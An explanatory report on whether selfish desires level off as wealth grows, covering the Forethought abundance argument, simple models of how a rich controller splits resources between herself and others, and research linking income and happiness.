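# Do Self-Interested Desires Level Off Once Material Needs Are Met?

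## What does it mean for selfish desires to level off, and why does it matter?

A desire levels off when each additional unit of a resource satisfies it less than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing marginal utility. For example, the first meal of the day matters a great deal to a hungry person, the third matters much less, and a tenth would do no good. Moral philosophers and economists have long asked whether this pattern holds for everything people want for themselves, however rich they become. The question has come up more recently in writing about the long-term future, where some authors expect a person, a government or a small group to gain control of far more resources than anyone in history has had.

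This report calls the people who decide how to use such a stock of resources "controllers". A self-interested desire is a desire for one's own experiences, life, possessions, rank or family line, rather than for the good of others in general. The self-interested share is the fraction of their resources that controllers spend on such desires. A common hope is that this share would be tiny because controllers would take what they wanted, find little use for more, and leave nearly everything for other purposes.

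### Epicurus and Smith

Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, divided desires in his *Letter to Menoeceus* into natural ones and empty ones. Hunger and thirst are natural, and a little food and drink satisfies them. Empty desires rest on false opinion; an ancient commentator's examples are desires for crowns and for statues in one's own honour. In the *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus held that the wealth people need by nature is limited and easy to get, while the wealth they want because of empty opinion has no limit. He advised people to give up empty desires, so his teaching is reassuring about controllers only if they follow that advice.

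Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the capacity of the stomach limits the desire for food, so a rich man eats no more than his poor neighbour, but that the desire for conveniences and ornaments, in buildings, dress, carriages and furniture, seems to have no certain boundary. Thomas Hobbes saw the desire for power as unlimited, and thought people seek more of it to keep what they already have. John Maynard Keynes saw the desire to be superior to others as unlimited.

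### The abundance argument

The modern argument for this hope is based on abundance. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, presents the argument and then criticises it. The essay considers a world in which artificial intelligence has automated the economy and the people who direct society are millions or even billions of times richer than people today.

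According to this argument, most people want things for themselves and also want, to some degree, to benefit others. The value of extra spending on oneself falls fast, while the value of extra spending on others falls slowly and may not fall at all, since saving a second life is about as good as saving the first. A person with little therefore spends it on herself. As she grows richer, extra spending on herself achieves less, until she could achieve more, by her own standards, by spending on others. From then on, most of what she gains goes to others. Even if her altruism is weak, a large enough fortune will bring her to this point, and she will want to use almost all of it altruistically, as long as the value of helping others holds up while the value of spending on herself keeps falling.

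The fortunes in question could be very large. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. The online essay *If the stars were given out today* divides the cosmos among the present owners of wealth, using the estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies from Toby Ord's paper *The Edges of Our Universe*. At the common figure of 100 billion stars per galaxy, that makes 2 × 10²¹ stars. An equal division among eight billion people would give each about 250 billion stars, or two and a half galaxies the size of the Milky Way. A division in proportion to wealth in 2022 would give about 4.4 million stars for every dollar, and people with less than $10,000 would average about 3% of a Milky Way each. The essay calls it hard to imagine that anyone's appetites would go unsatisfied on such terms. The outlook is worse if settlement stops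 at the edge of our own galaxy, because a star would then cost about $4,500 and the poorest group would average 0.16 of a star per person.

A controller who held the whole endowment and kept one part in a million for personal use would still have 20,000 galaxies. Much of the argument's intuitive appeal comes from that number.

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept part of the argument. They agree it gives good reason to think that if anyone deliberately decides how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, including those with constant or even increasing returns. But they deny that these preferences have to be altruistic. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might want ever more shrines to his own image, or a larger art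 installation than his rival's. In a shorter Forethought summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill adds the example of a person who collects galaxies like stamps. He and Moorhouse conclude in the full essay that abundance will probably raise the altruistic share of spending, but that it gives no strong reason to expect altruism to take most of the total.

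Moorhouse and MacAskill also treat billionaires' current giving as weak evidence that wealth will not bring altruism. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is even weaker evidence about selfish desires, because billionaires who don't give the money away may not be spending it on themselves either. They may simply keep it invested without having decided how it will eventually be used.

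### Barnett and a commenter

In an earlier exchange about the same disagreement, Barnett (2023) predicted that people who had AI systems obedient to their wishes would use them mainly to raise their own consumption. His Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, pointed to American household spending in 2019, of which 3.1% went to voluntary gifts and charity. He thought most of the rest went to the household itself or to family and friends. People today are many times richer than their ancestors of a few centuries ago, but the extra wealth has not made them exceptionally selfless.

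One commenter asked what selfish consumption would look like a million years from now, with mature technology. The commenter expected selfish desires to be "fairly easily satiated" at that level of wealth, so that moral values, which can absorb resources at any scale, would dominate, but added that "it might just be my imagination failing me". Barnett answered that it was very unclear whether selfish preferences could be satiated in any meaningful sense, because people now are not obviously more altruistic than their ancestors, at least by the fraction of income they give to charity.

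Neither side had much evidence. The growth in incomes since 1800 is small compared with a millionfold increase, and a defender of the premise replied in a related discussion that most people have not yet run out of things to buy for themselves, though many billionaires have. The same person asked why someone who owned a good part of a solar system could not meet 99% of their selfish desires with less than 1% of their resources. That is a fair challenge, but it relies on the difficulty of imagining new wants, which people have been bad at predicting. A landowner in the year 1000 could not have listed air travel or antibiotics among the things he would buy with more money.

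### Four senses of levelling off

Barnett and the commenter both used the word "satiated", which can mean several things. In the strict sense, a desire is satiated when more resources would add nothing to its satisfaction. A weaker claim is that the desire has bounded utility, so satisfaction may always rise a little further but can never pass a fixed ceiling. A still weaker claim is that utility diminishes without a bound. Each star then adds less satisfaction than the one before, but enough stars will raise satisfaction past any given level. The usual example is logarithmic utility, where every doubling of resources adds the same amount of satisfaction. A linear desire does not level off at all, since twice the resources bring twice the satisfaction.

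The table gives one formula for each case, where x is the number of stars a controller devotes to the desire. The last column applies the 99% test to a controller who holds the entire endowment. The formulas are illustrations and aren't based on measurements of anyone's desires.

| Sense | Example | Gain from going from 1 million to 2 million stars | Stars needed for 99% of what the whole endowment could give |
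|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated | Rises to x = 1, then flat | None | Fewer than 1 |
| Bounded | x / (x + 1) | About half a millionth of the ceiling | 99 |
| Diminishing, unbounded | log x | The same as going from 1 star to 2 | About 61% of all the stars |
| Linear | x | A million times the gain from the first star | 99% of all the stars |

The figure for the logarithm depends on counting one star as zero satisfaction, and a more generous starting point would lower it. Even so, the second and third rows differ greatly. A controller with this kind of bounded desire gets nearly full satisfaction from a hundred stars. The desire is resource-satiable, meaning that a small part of the available resources nearly fulfils it. A controller with the logarithmic desire still has reason to acquire more. Linear desires are the clearest example of resource-hungry desires, which almost any additional resources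 would satisfy further.

Three of the four rows involve diminishing marginal utility at some level of wealth. Evidence that an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one is compatible with all three, so it cannot show that a ceiling exists. Smith's remark that the desire for ornaments has no boundary excludes only the first row, since a person with a bounded desire would also keep accepting palaces forever, while gaining less and less from each.

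Only a satiated desire stops absorbing resources by itself. How much a controller devotes to any other desire depends on what else the controller wants and how fast the returns to each purpose fall. If the controller had no other purpose, even a bounded desire would absorb the entire endowment, because there would be nothing better to do with it.

A person also has many self-interested desires at once, and these can fall into different rows. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a post on the forum LessWrong from about January 2010, Wei Dai suggested that most human values do not scale well with resources. Only a few may remain hard to satiate for someone who had a whole galaxy or universe to use, and those few would then shape most of the future. He imagined an alien with every ordinary human value plus an overriding wish to fill the universe with matter in a state of pure pleasure.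 The alien behaves much like anyone else while that wish is infeasible, but once it has the means to fulfill the wish, the future turns out very simple.

Dai meant the example to apply to values in general, but it matters especially for selfish ones. The self-interested share becomes small only if every weighty selfish desire levels off. If the desires for food, comfort, health and entertainment all level off but one selfish desire stays linear, that desire will dominate as wealth grows. It may not show in present behaviour, since nobody today can act on a wish for a thousand galaxies. Dai was unsure whether human values have this structure. He also noted that his reasoning assumes values add up independently. If a selfish value multiplies the worth of another value, for instance because a controller cares about a great civilisation only if he lives to preside over it, then tallying desires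 separately will give the wrong answer.

### Contentment, demand and ideology

"Levelling off" can also refer to a feeling or to a pattern of choice, and one can level off without the other. A collector may be content with his life and still bid at the next auction, while a man who always feels dissatisfied may have stopped buying things because he has noticed that they do not help. The self-interested share depends on choices, so research on happiness and income is relevant only to the extent that people stop demanding resources when those resources stop making them feel better. Forethought gives examples of people who would not stop. Someone who wants to own more galaxies for the sake of owning them has no reason to stop when his feelings plateau.

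Sources differ on which desires count as self-interested. Barnett groups spending on family and friends with selfish spending because he contrasts it with impartial altruism. Under the definition used here, leaving wealth to descendants is self-interested, but helping a friend is self-interested only if the controller wants something personal from it. The defender who posed the 99% challenge was inclined to treat status symbols as a separate problem from selfish consumption. The definition here includes the desire for rank, so an answer that sets status aside covers only part of the premise.

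Ideological desires are not selfish in this sense. A ruler who covers planets with temples because he believes a god requires them is not serving himself, however much he spends, whereas one who covers them with monuments to his own name is. Forethought treats ideology as a separate reason that abundance might not lead to good outcomes. People may act on a moral view they have never examined, or let their advisers reason only within a creed they refuse to question, and such commitments can absorb unlimited resources. The hope that vast wealth will be used well therefore needs separate support for the claim that selfish spending shrinks to a small share and the claim that the rest goes to something good, since the second could be completely wrong even if the first were certain.

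### What depends on the answer

Levelling off matters less than one might expect for whether ordinary people could live well under rich and selfish controllers. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* makes light of the fear that a few oligarchs will own the future. One AI executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, and the post's joke is that, at cosmic scale, the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies. This depends on a controller giving something away, which he could do even if his selfish desires never levelled off. If controllers kept 99.9% of the cosmic endowment, the remaining 0.1% would still come to 20 million galaxies.

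Whether selfish desires level off matters for how most resources are used, and the four senses of "level off" have very different implications for that use. For anyone who thinks the best use of distant galaxies would be far better than a merely harmless one, it matters a great deal whether those who control the galaxies want them for themselves.

Whether selfish desires level off also affects what other people could get by bargaining. Suppose one group wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way and another wants to fill the remaining galaxies with happy beings. They can agree on a division that gives both almost everything they want. Forethought considers trades like this the most likely route to a very good future. Selfish controllers whose desires level off would be easy to trade with, since they could give up most of their galaxies and lose little that they value. Controllers with linear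 desires would lose just as much from each additional galaxy they gave up.

Timing may matter too. In his summary for Forethought, MacAskill points out that many groups might come to value resources linearly after they become rich, because they will already have satisfied the part of their preferences that levels off. A bargain that would have taken few resources to strike beforehand could then be impossible. In the full essay, Forethought guesses that if one person in N has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about ten in N of the people whose preferences of any kind are approximately linear. Their share is ten times larger in this group because few other people today want things on a cosmic scale. The guess already allows for some selfish people developing such wants once they are very rich, but if most of them did, altruists would lose most of this advantage.

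## How fast must selfish returns fall for the selfish share to become small?

Selfish returns have to fall faster than the returns to whatever else a controller cares about, and a simple model shows how much faster. Suppose a controller divides wealth W between self-interested spending, c, and spending on other people, g. The marginal utility of each kind of spending is the extra satisfaction she gets from one more unit of it. If one marginal utility is higher than the other, she can do better by moving spending toward the purpose with the higher one. She has no reason to change the split once the two are equal.

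### When helping others never loses its value

In the simplest version, her total satisfaction is a·ln(c) + b·g, where c is her spending on herself, g is her spending on others, and the weights a and b are how much she cares about herself and about others. Returns to spending on herself are logarithmic, so an extra unit adds a/c, which falls as c grows. Returns to spending on others are linear, so an extra unit always adds b. The two are equal when c = a/b. If her wealth is below a/b, she spends it all on herself. If it is above a/b, she keeps that amount and gives away the rest, whether her wealth is ten times a/b or a billion times. If she cares less about others, she keeps more, but the amount still doesn't grow with her wealth.

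In *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the Forethought essays, MacAskill (2025) expresses the abundance argument by writing a person's satisfaction as f(x) + y, where x is what she gets for herself, y is what she gives to others, and f has diminishing returns. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

For the result to hold, the value of an extra selfish unit must at some point drop below b. Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee this. If the value fell towards a floor above b, the controller would never give anything away, even though each unit she spent on herself brought less than the one before.

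### When both kinds of returns fall

The value of helping others can also fall as spending on them rises. The elasticity of marginal utility measures how fast this happens, and we write it as η for spending on oneself and θ for spending on others. When spending on oneself doubles, an extra unit loses half its value if η = 1 and three quarters if η = 2. If someone spends c on themselves and g on others, the two marginal utilities are a/c^η and b/g^θ, where a and b are the weights on each kind of spending. Setting these equal makes c proportional to g^(θ/η). The ratio θ/η therefore determines how the division changes as wealth grows, while the weights affect where it starts.

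Suppose a controller starts with wealth W = 1, spends 0.9 on herself and gives away 0.1. Her wealth then grows a billionfold while her preferences stay the same. The figures below are illustrative.

| η (self) | θ (others) | Spent on herself at W = 1 billion | Selfish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (linear) | 0.9 | About one part in a billion |
| 2 | 1 | About 90,000 | 0.009% |
| 1.5 | 1 | About 4.2 million | 0.4% |
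| 1 | 1 | 900 million | 90% |
| 1 | 1.5 | All but about 107,000 | 99.99% |

For the selfish share to fall to a half after a billionfold increase in wealth, η has to be about 1.11 times θ. The ratio has to be about 1.24 for the share to fall to 10%, and about 1.42 for it to fall to 1%. The required ratio is lower for larger increases in wealth, because the share keeps shrinking as wealth grows whenever η is greater than θ.

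Utility from selfish spending has an upper limit when η is above 1. The controller with η = 1.5 still multiplies her own spending by more than four million, because her returns from helping others are falling too.

The value of θ depends on what kind of altruism she has. Suppose she wants to make a fixed number of other people richer, and their returns fall as fast as hers. Then θ will be close to η once her gifts are large compared with what those people already have, and she will still keep about 90%. For θ to stay near zero, she must be able to find or create new beneficiaries whose needs are as pressing as those of the people she has already helped. The reassuring result in the first row of the table therefore assumes both that her selfish desires level off and that she values each additional life as much as the last.

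### Adding one linear want for herself

The controller described earlier has logarithmic returns for herself and linear returns for others. Suppose technology lets her buy a new personal good with linear returns, such as additional copies of herself, and she values a unit of it 1% more than a unit of help to others. The new good is then always a better purchase than help for others, so she cuts her ordinary selfish spending from 0.9 to about 0.89 and spends everything else on the new good. Others get nothing, and the selfish share rises from one part in a billion to 100%. If she valued the new good 1% less than helping others, she would buy none of it.

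This switch is so abrupt because both desires are linear, so all the wealth goes to the one with the greater weight. When returns fall at different rates, even a very weak desire can end up with most of the wealth if its returns fall more slowly. Suppose a controller has logarithmic returns both for herself and for others, and spends 90% of her wealth on herself and 10% on others. She also has a selfish want with linear returns, and at W = 1 a unit of wealth spent on it is worth a millionth as much to her as a unit spent on anything else she buys. She spends nothing on this want until her wealth has grown a millionfold, and then spends every further unit on it. At W = 1 billion, 99.9% of her wealth goes to the linear want and 0.01% goes to other people.

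As wealth grows, most additional spending therefore eventually goes to the desire whose returns fall most slowly. Giving that desire a smaller weight only raises the level of wealth at which this happens. The same is true of altruism. If the weak linear want had been a wish to help others, they would have received more than 99.9% of her wealth.

### Measured rates

Economists have estimated η because a government that weighs costs to some people against benefits to others needs to know how much more a pound matters to the poor than to the rich. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used six large surveys that asked people about their household income and how happy or satisfied they were. The surveys collected about 212,000 responses from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The economists allowed for differences in age, sex, education, marriage and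 work, and looked for the value of η that best fitted the relation between income and reported happiness.

The six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34. The combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37), and it varied little by sex or age. At 1.26, an extra dollar is worth about 18 times as much to someone with $10,000 a year as to someone with $100,000. With logarithmic utility, the ratio would be 10.

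Happy people may be unable to report further gains on a scale that stops at ten, which would make returns appear to fall faster than they do. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only to 1.24.

Other researchers infer η from what people do. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, used four methods:

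- They worked out what η would have to be if British income tax were meant to cost every taxpayer an equal amount of satisfaction.
- They looked at how households shift spending between years.
- They looked at how demand for particular goods responds to income and prices.
- They looked at how much people pay for insurance.

Their central estimate was 1.5, and the confidence interval excluded 1, the value the British Treasury then used. They also cite a 2018 survey of more than 200 experts on discounting, in which the mean was 1.3 and the median was 1. Individual studies vary far more. Layard and colleagues note that estimates from risky choices range from about zero in a study of game shows to more than 10 in a study of insurance purchases.

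Most of the central estimates of η are at or above 1, which gives some support to the idea that satisfaction has a ceiling. But with η = 1.5, a person would have to spend 10,000 times as much as she does now to get 99% of the way from her present satisfaction to the ceiling. With η = 1.26, she would have to spend about 50 million times as much.

Small differences in η also greatly change the result in the worked example. If θ = 1, an η of 1.26 leaves a selfish share of about 7% after a billionfold increase in wealth. The low end of the survey interval, 1.16, leaves 28%, and the high end, 1.37, leaves a little under 2%. The estimate is precise enough for tax policy, but not for determining whether selfish spending would be negligible or more than a quarter of the total. The surveys also do not estimate θ, and the result depends on θ as much as on η.

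### From fifty-fold to twenty orders of magnitude

The surveys cover a fairly narrow range of incomes. In Layard and colleagues' charts, the highest incomes are about 55 times the lowest. The researchers left out the 5% of people at each extreme of income, where they saw no clear relation between income and happiness, and they attributed the lack of a relation to measurement error and temporary swings in income. Four of the six surveys recorded income only in bands, and the researchers assigned everyone in the top band an income of 1.5 times its lower limit. The data therefore provide little evidence about millionaires, let alone about someone who controls the cosmic endowment and is perhaps twenty orders of magnitude richer than anyone in the sample.

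Very different preferences can look the same over a 55-fold range. Imagine a person whose selfish returns fall at exactly 1.26 but who also has the kind of linear want described above, so weak that at an average income it adds one part in a million to the value of an extra dollar. No survey could detect it. Yet at about 58,000 times the average income, she would get more value from spending an extra dollar on the linear want than on anything else for herself. Extrapolating can also err in the other direction, because a desire that follows a smooth curve up to a surgeon's income might stop entirely at a billionaire's.

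Extrapolation also assumes that the things people can buy stay the same. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde whose only consumer good is horses. Its economists would probably find that satisfaction rises towards a ceiling as people get more horses, and they would be right about horses. But a middle-class American today seems better off than a middle-class member of the Horde could be with any number of horses, because new goods have raised the ceiling.

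Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. They also suggest that an extra dollar of spending may be worth almost nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos. If so, at least two people's selfish desires for the goods now on sale have nearly levelled off. They offer this as a motivating example and have not measured it.

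In his talk, Trammell gives a model with N goods that are poor substitutes for one another. The consumer spreads her spending evenly over all of them, and her satisfaction from each good has a ceiling. The value of an extra unit of spending depends on how much she spends per good, so doubling her spending lowers that value if N stays the same but not if N also doubles.

This greatly changes the result for the controller with logarithmic returns for herself and linear returns for others. She now keeps 0.9 for each kind of good, so her selfish spending grows in proportion to N. If N and her wealth both grew a billionfold, she would keep 90% of her wealth, just as if her altruistic returns fell as fast as her selfish ones. If N grew only with the square root of her wealth, she would keep about 0.003%. The self-interested share therefore depends on how many really new kinds of personal goods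 a technologically advanced civilisation could invent. Trammell points out that larger loaves of bread do not count, because buying two ordinary loaves gives the same benefit.

Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Trammell argues that standard growth models, which combine new products into a single quantity of consumption, overstate how far future growth will lead people to replace consumption with other things. The abundance argument relies on this kind of replacement.

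The same idea could explain why people appear more averse to risk than to uneven spending over time. Someone may have little use for three times as much money today, but still save for a richer future because she expects there to be new things to buy. Estimates of how fast her returns fall would then be lower if based on her saving than on her insurance choices, even if her returns fall steeply at any given moment. Groom and Maddison found no significant difference between their methods in British data, so this explanation is not established.

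Trammell and Jones have also proposed a way to measure welfare without requiring a single fixed curve. In the working paper *When GDP Misleads*, they infer the growth of lifetime satisfaction from changes in how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. This could show whether satisfaction has kept rising as new goods arrived, but not how many important new goods remain to be invented.

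### What billionaires give away

Billionaires are the closest available test of the model, and Forethought estimates that they give away 6% of an assumed 5% return on their wealth. In his notes, MacAskill estimates the amount they give from the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so he attributes about a quarter of the giving to them, or $40–50 billion. As a check, the 50 biggest American donors gave around $16 billion in 2024, and about a third of billionaires live in the United States.

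The 6% figure compares gifts with income, and billionaires reinvest most of their income. MacAskill puts giving at perhaps 20–50% of their spending, though he says their consumption is hard to estimate. The choice between these figures makes a large difference. Suppose a household gives away 3.1% of its spending, the American figure that Barnett used, and its total spending then grows a thousandfold. In the model, it then gives away 3.1% if η equals θ, about 16% if η is 1.26 times θ, about 44% if η is 1.5 times θ, and 99.9% if its altruism is linear.

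If giving were 20–50% of outlays, the implied ratio of η to θ would be between about 1.3 and 1.55. If all the reinvested money counted as selfish spending, giving would be 6% and the implied ratio would be 1.1. In the billionfold example, the selfish share would be about 54% at a ratio of 1.1 and about 0.3% at 1.55. The model could therefore predict a selfish future or a generous one, depending on what billionaires eventually do with money they have not yet spent.

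The figures are evidence against the simplest version of the hope, that ordinary people already have linear altruism and only need more money to act on it. If that were true, most billionaires would be giving away nearly everything they did not invest. Forethought also reports very little correlation between people's wealth and the proportion they give to charity, and possibly a negative one within rich countries. If selfish returns fell much faster than altruistic ones for most people, richer people should give a clearly larger proportion.

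This evidence is still weak. It compares different people, and those who become billionaires may have already cared more about money. Some billionaires may plan to give most of their wealth away when they die. Billionaires' gifts may also serve selfish purposes. Billionaires can buy only what exists today, and Forethought expects advanced technology to create more ways to spend on oneself. A controller could therefore give a smaller share than today's billionaires do, even with the same preferences.

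### Bargaining before and after the wealth arrives

If a weak linear want takes over only above some level of wealth, the timing of bargains over distant resources matters. Suppose the controller whose linear want is worth a millionth as much to her as other spending at W = 1 wants to own distant galaxies. Someone else wants to fill those galaxies with happy beings and offers to buy her claims to them. While her wealth is 1, she would sell claims to a thousand units of distant resources for slightly more than a thousandth of a unit to spend now, or about a millionth of a unit for each. Once her wealth has passed a million, an extra unit of ordinary spending is worth no more to her than a unit of galaxies, so she would demand at least one unit for each unit she sold. Her price has risen about a millionfold, though her preferences have not changed. MacAskill makes the same point about Nash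 bargaining, in which the parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal.

Two parties with linear desires can still gain something from a late bargain if one use of resources serves both. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. But Forethought considers large gains from trade especially unlikely between people with linear desires who care equally about all periods of time, because the best use of a galaxy for one of them is usually worth little to the other.

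An early bargain would have to bind people's later selves, because someone who sold her galaxies cheaply would want them back once she was rich. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make such contracts enforceable. People would also have to bargain without knowing what they will want when they are rich. MacAskill sees an advantage in a similar ignorance, since people who do not yet know what they would value after long reflection may be more willing now than later to accept a widely endorsed way of settling the matter.

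## Does well-being stop rising at high incomes?

Research on income and happiness provides direct evidence on whether satisfaction has a ceiling, and some of it covers people far richer than those in the surveys used to estimate η. Researchers measure two kinds of well-being. Emotional well-being is how good or bad people feel from day to day. Life evaluation, which includes life satisfaction, is how people judge their lives when they think about them.

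### The $75,000 plateau

The best-known claim of a ceiling comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton, in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010). They analysed more than 450,000 responses from 2008 and 2009 to a survey of 1,000 Americans a day by the polling company Gallup. Gallup asked yes-or-no questions about people's feelings the previous day, such as enjoyment, worry, sadness and stress. It also asked people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible.

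People with household incomes of $90,000 to $120,000 reported slightly more pleasant feelings, and less worry and sadness, than people with $60,000 to $90,000. Those above $120,000 did no better than the group just below them. The top two groups had more than 110,000 people between them, so even a small difference should have shown up. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that emotional well-being stops improving at about $75,000 a year, the middle of the band in which the rise seemed to end. Inflation brings that to about $112,000 today, according to The Hustle's *How much money does happiness cost in 2026?*

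Scores on the ladder kept rising at high incomes, by 0.23 of a step from the $60,000–$90,000 group to the next group up, and by another 0.23 from that group to the one above $120,000. So even in the data that made the plateau famous, people who wanted a life they would rate higher still had a reason to want more money.

### Killingsworth's reply and the joint reanalysis

Matthew Killingsworth, a happiness researcher at the Wharton School, found no plateau in either experienced well-being or life satisfaction. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he collected 1,725,994 reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Their phones prompted them at random moments of the day to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Some also rated their satisfaction with life on a similar scale.

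Both measures rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. For momentary feelings, the slope was 0.109 among people earning up to $80,000 and 0.110 among people earning more. If the rise had stopped at $75,000, the second slope would have been much lower.

Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had created the plateau. Someone who answers yes to every question about pleasant feelings cannot report feeling even better. In the studies that had found a plateau, over 70% of responses from even the poorest group were already at the highest level of positive feeling. On his continuous line, only 5.5% of responses were at the top.

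Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the phone data together in an adversarial collaboration, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) ranked people by happiness within each income band and compared those at the same rank across bands. At the 15th percentile, where people are less happy than 85% of others with similar incomes, happiness rose quickly up to $100,000 and hardly at all after that. In the middle of the ranking, it rose at the same rate above $100,000 as below. At the 85th percentile, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

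The plateau therefore existed only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as bereavement and clinical depression. They also accept that the 2010 questions had a ceiling effect, because so many people got the best possible score that the questions could not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. They compare the questions to a dementia test, which identifies people with serious problems but gives nearly everyone else full marks.

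Some measures of daily feelings do not rise with income. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of an American time-use survey and a German household survey that found no relation between income and daily happiness. In his review of this work, Killingsworth notes that richer people in both countries reported less sadness. He argues that such surveys rely on people remembering their feelings accurately. His own participants reported their feelings in the moment, but they were volunteers, not a representative sample.

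### How large the effect is

In the phone data, median happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how people felt. The correlation for life satisfaction was 0.17. In the Gallup data, quadrupling income was associated with about the same improvement in feelings as a weekend, and the effect was less than a third the size of a headache's. In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum titled *Money barely increases happiness*, a happiness researcher suggested that this would have been a better title for the 2021 paper, with an exception for people who really value money.

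Momentary happiness rose with income over four times as steeply among people who rated money as more important than average as among people who rated it as less important. Averages could therefore understate how much happier great wealth would make a controller who had sought it eagerly.

Killingsworth also looked for reasons why richer people feel better. People's sense of control over their lives could account for 74% of the relation between income and happiness, and trouble paying bills for 38%, though the two overlap. Both benefits could stop growing as income rises. A person can have no trouble paying bills at an income far below a billionaire's, and someone who already directs a whole society may have little more control over her own life to gain. However, comparing people at one moment cannot prove that control makes the rich happier.

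Killingsworth's 2025 study of nearly 30,000 employed Americans, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier, but Not at Work*, suggests that work hides part of the benefit of a higher income. Outside working hours, happiness rose steadily with income. At work it was flat or falling for most people, although those with personal incomes of $200,000 to $600,000 were the happiest there. Killingsworth thinks longer hours, stress and responsibility may offset the advantages of well-paid jobs. People with more income from other household members were happier both at work and outside it. If job demands do make high earners less happy, a person with the same money and no job might gain more from it than the general results suggest.

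### Millionaires and billionaires

Only 1.2% of the phone study's sample had household incomes above $500,000, and Killingsworth treated them all as earning $625,000. To study richer people, Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared 33,269 people from his American research with two wealthy groups that other researchers had surveyed: 49 people from the 1983 Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth more than $125 million, and 2,129 millionaires in 17 countries. All three groups had rated their life satisfaction in answer to nearly identical questions.

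Average scores on the seven-point scale, as reported in Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024), were:

| Group | Average life satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Income of about $15,000–$30,000 | Just above 4 |
| Income of around $100,000 | About 4.6 |
| Wealth in the millions or billions | 5.5 to 6 |

The difference in well-being between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the difference between middle- and low-income people. If this pattern is right, well-being keeps rising well above the income of a comfortable professional.

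Killingsworth published the study himself, and Newser's *When It Comes to Wealth, There's No Happiness Plateau* describes it as not peer-reviewed. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, adds that the study does not show that money causes happiness, and that nobody had asked the wealthy groups about their moment-to-moment feelings.

Wealth may explain only part of the gap. The 2,129 millionaires come from the first of two surveys in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (2018), by Grant Donnelly and three co-authors. They had large assets, but their median personal income was only between $100,000 and $149,999, and more than a third received less than $50,000 a year. Their average score was 5.8, about 1.2 points above that of the Americans who earned around $100,000. But the samples differed in more than wealth. The millionaires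 were mostly middle-aged and 70% were men, while the participants in Killingsworth's 2021 study had a median age of 33 and 36% were men. The millionaires also lived in many countries and had agreed to take part in a survey for a large financial institution.

Comparing millionaires with one another avoids some of these problems and yields much smaller differences. Donnelly and colleagues found no difference in life satisfaction between people worth $1.5–2.9 million and those worth $3–7.9 million. People worth $8–14.9 million were slightly more satisfied. There was a similar but weaker difference above $15 million that was not statistically significant. Average scores for the four groups ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7.

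Their second survey covered 2,026 people worth at least $1 million and used a ten-point happiness scale. Only people worth more than $10 million were happier than the least wealthy group, and average scores ranged from 7.72 to 8.03. In both surveys, people who had earned their money were a little happier than those who had inherited it or married into it. A controller's happiness might therefore depend partly on how she got her resources.

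Neither survey shows a complete plateau, but they give little support to the steep rise in the 2024 comparison. The top groups also had no upper limit, so a person worth $15 million was grouped with billionaires. The evidence on people worth hundreds of millions comes mainly from the 49 members of the Forbes list, who were somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas.

### Lottery winners

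In all of these comparisons, happiness might lead to wealth as well as result from it. Donnelly and colleagues cite evidence that happier people are more likely to finish university, get promoted and earn more. Lotteries help to separate cause from effect because players win by chance.

The early lottery studies were small. In a 1978 study described by Donnelly and colleagues, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners, whose prizes averaged about $480,000, with people from the same areas who had not won. The winners were no happier, and they took less pleasure in ordinary activities such as seeing friends. Gardner and Oswald reported in 2007 on 137 winners of about $200,000 on average. These winners had more mental stress in the year of the win and slightly better psychological well-being two years later.

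Killingsworth cites the larger Swedish study by Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, *Long-run effects of lottery wealth on psychological well-being*, among other works, for the finding that people with more money tend to judge their lives more favourably. Lottery evidence can show that money has some effect, but the effect of a prize that pays off a mortgage is little evidence of what a second billion would do.

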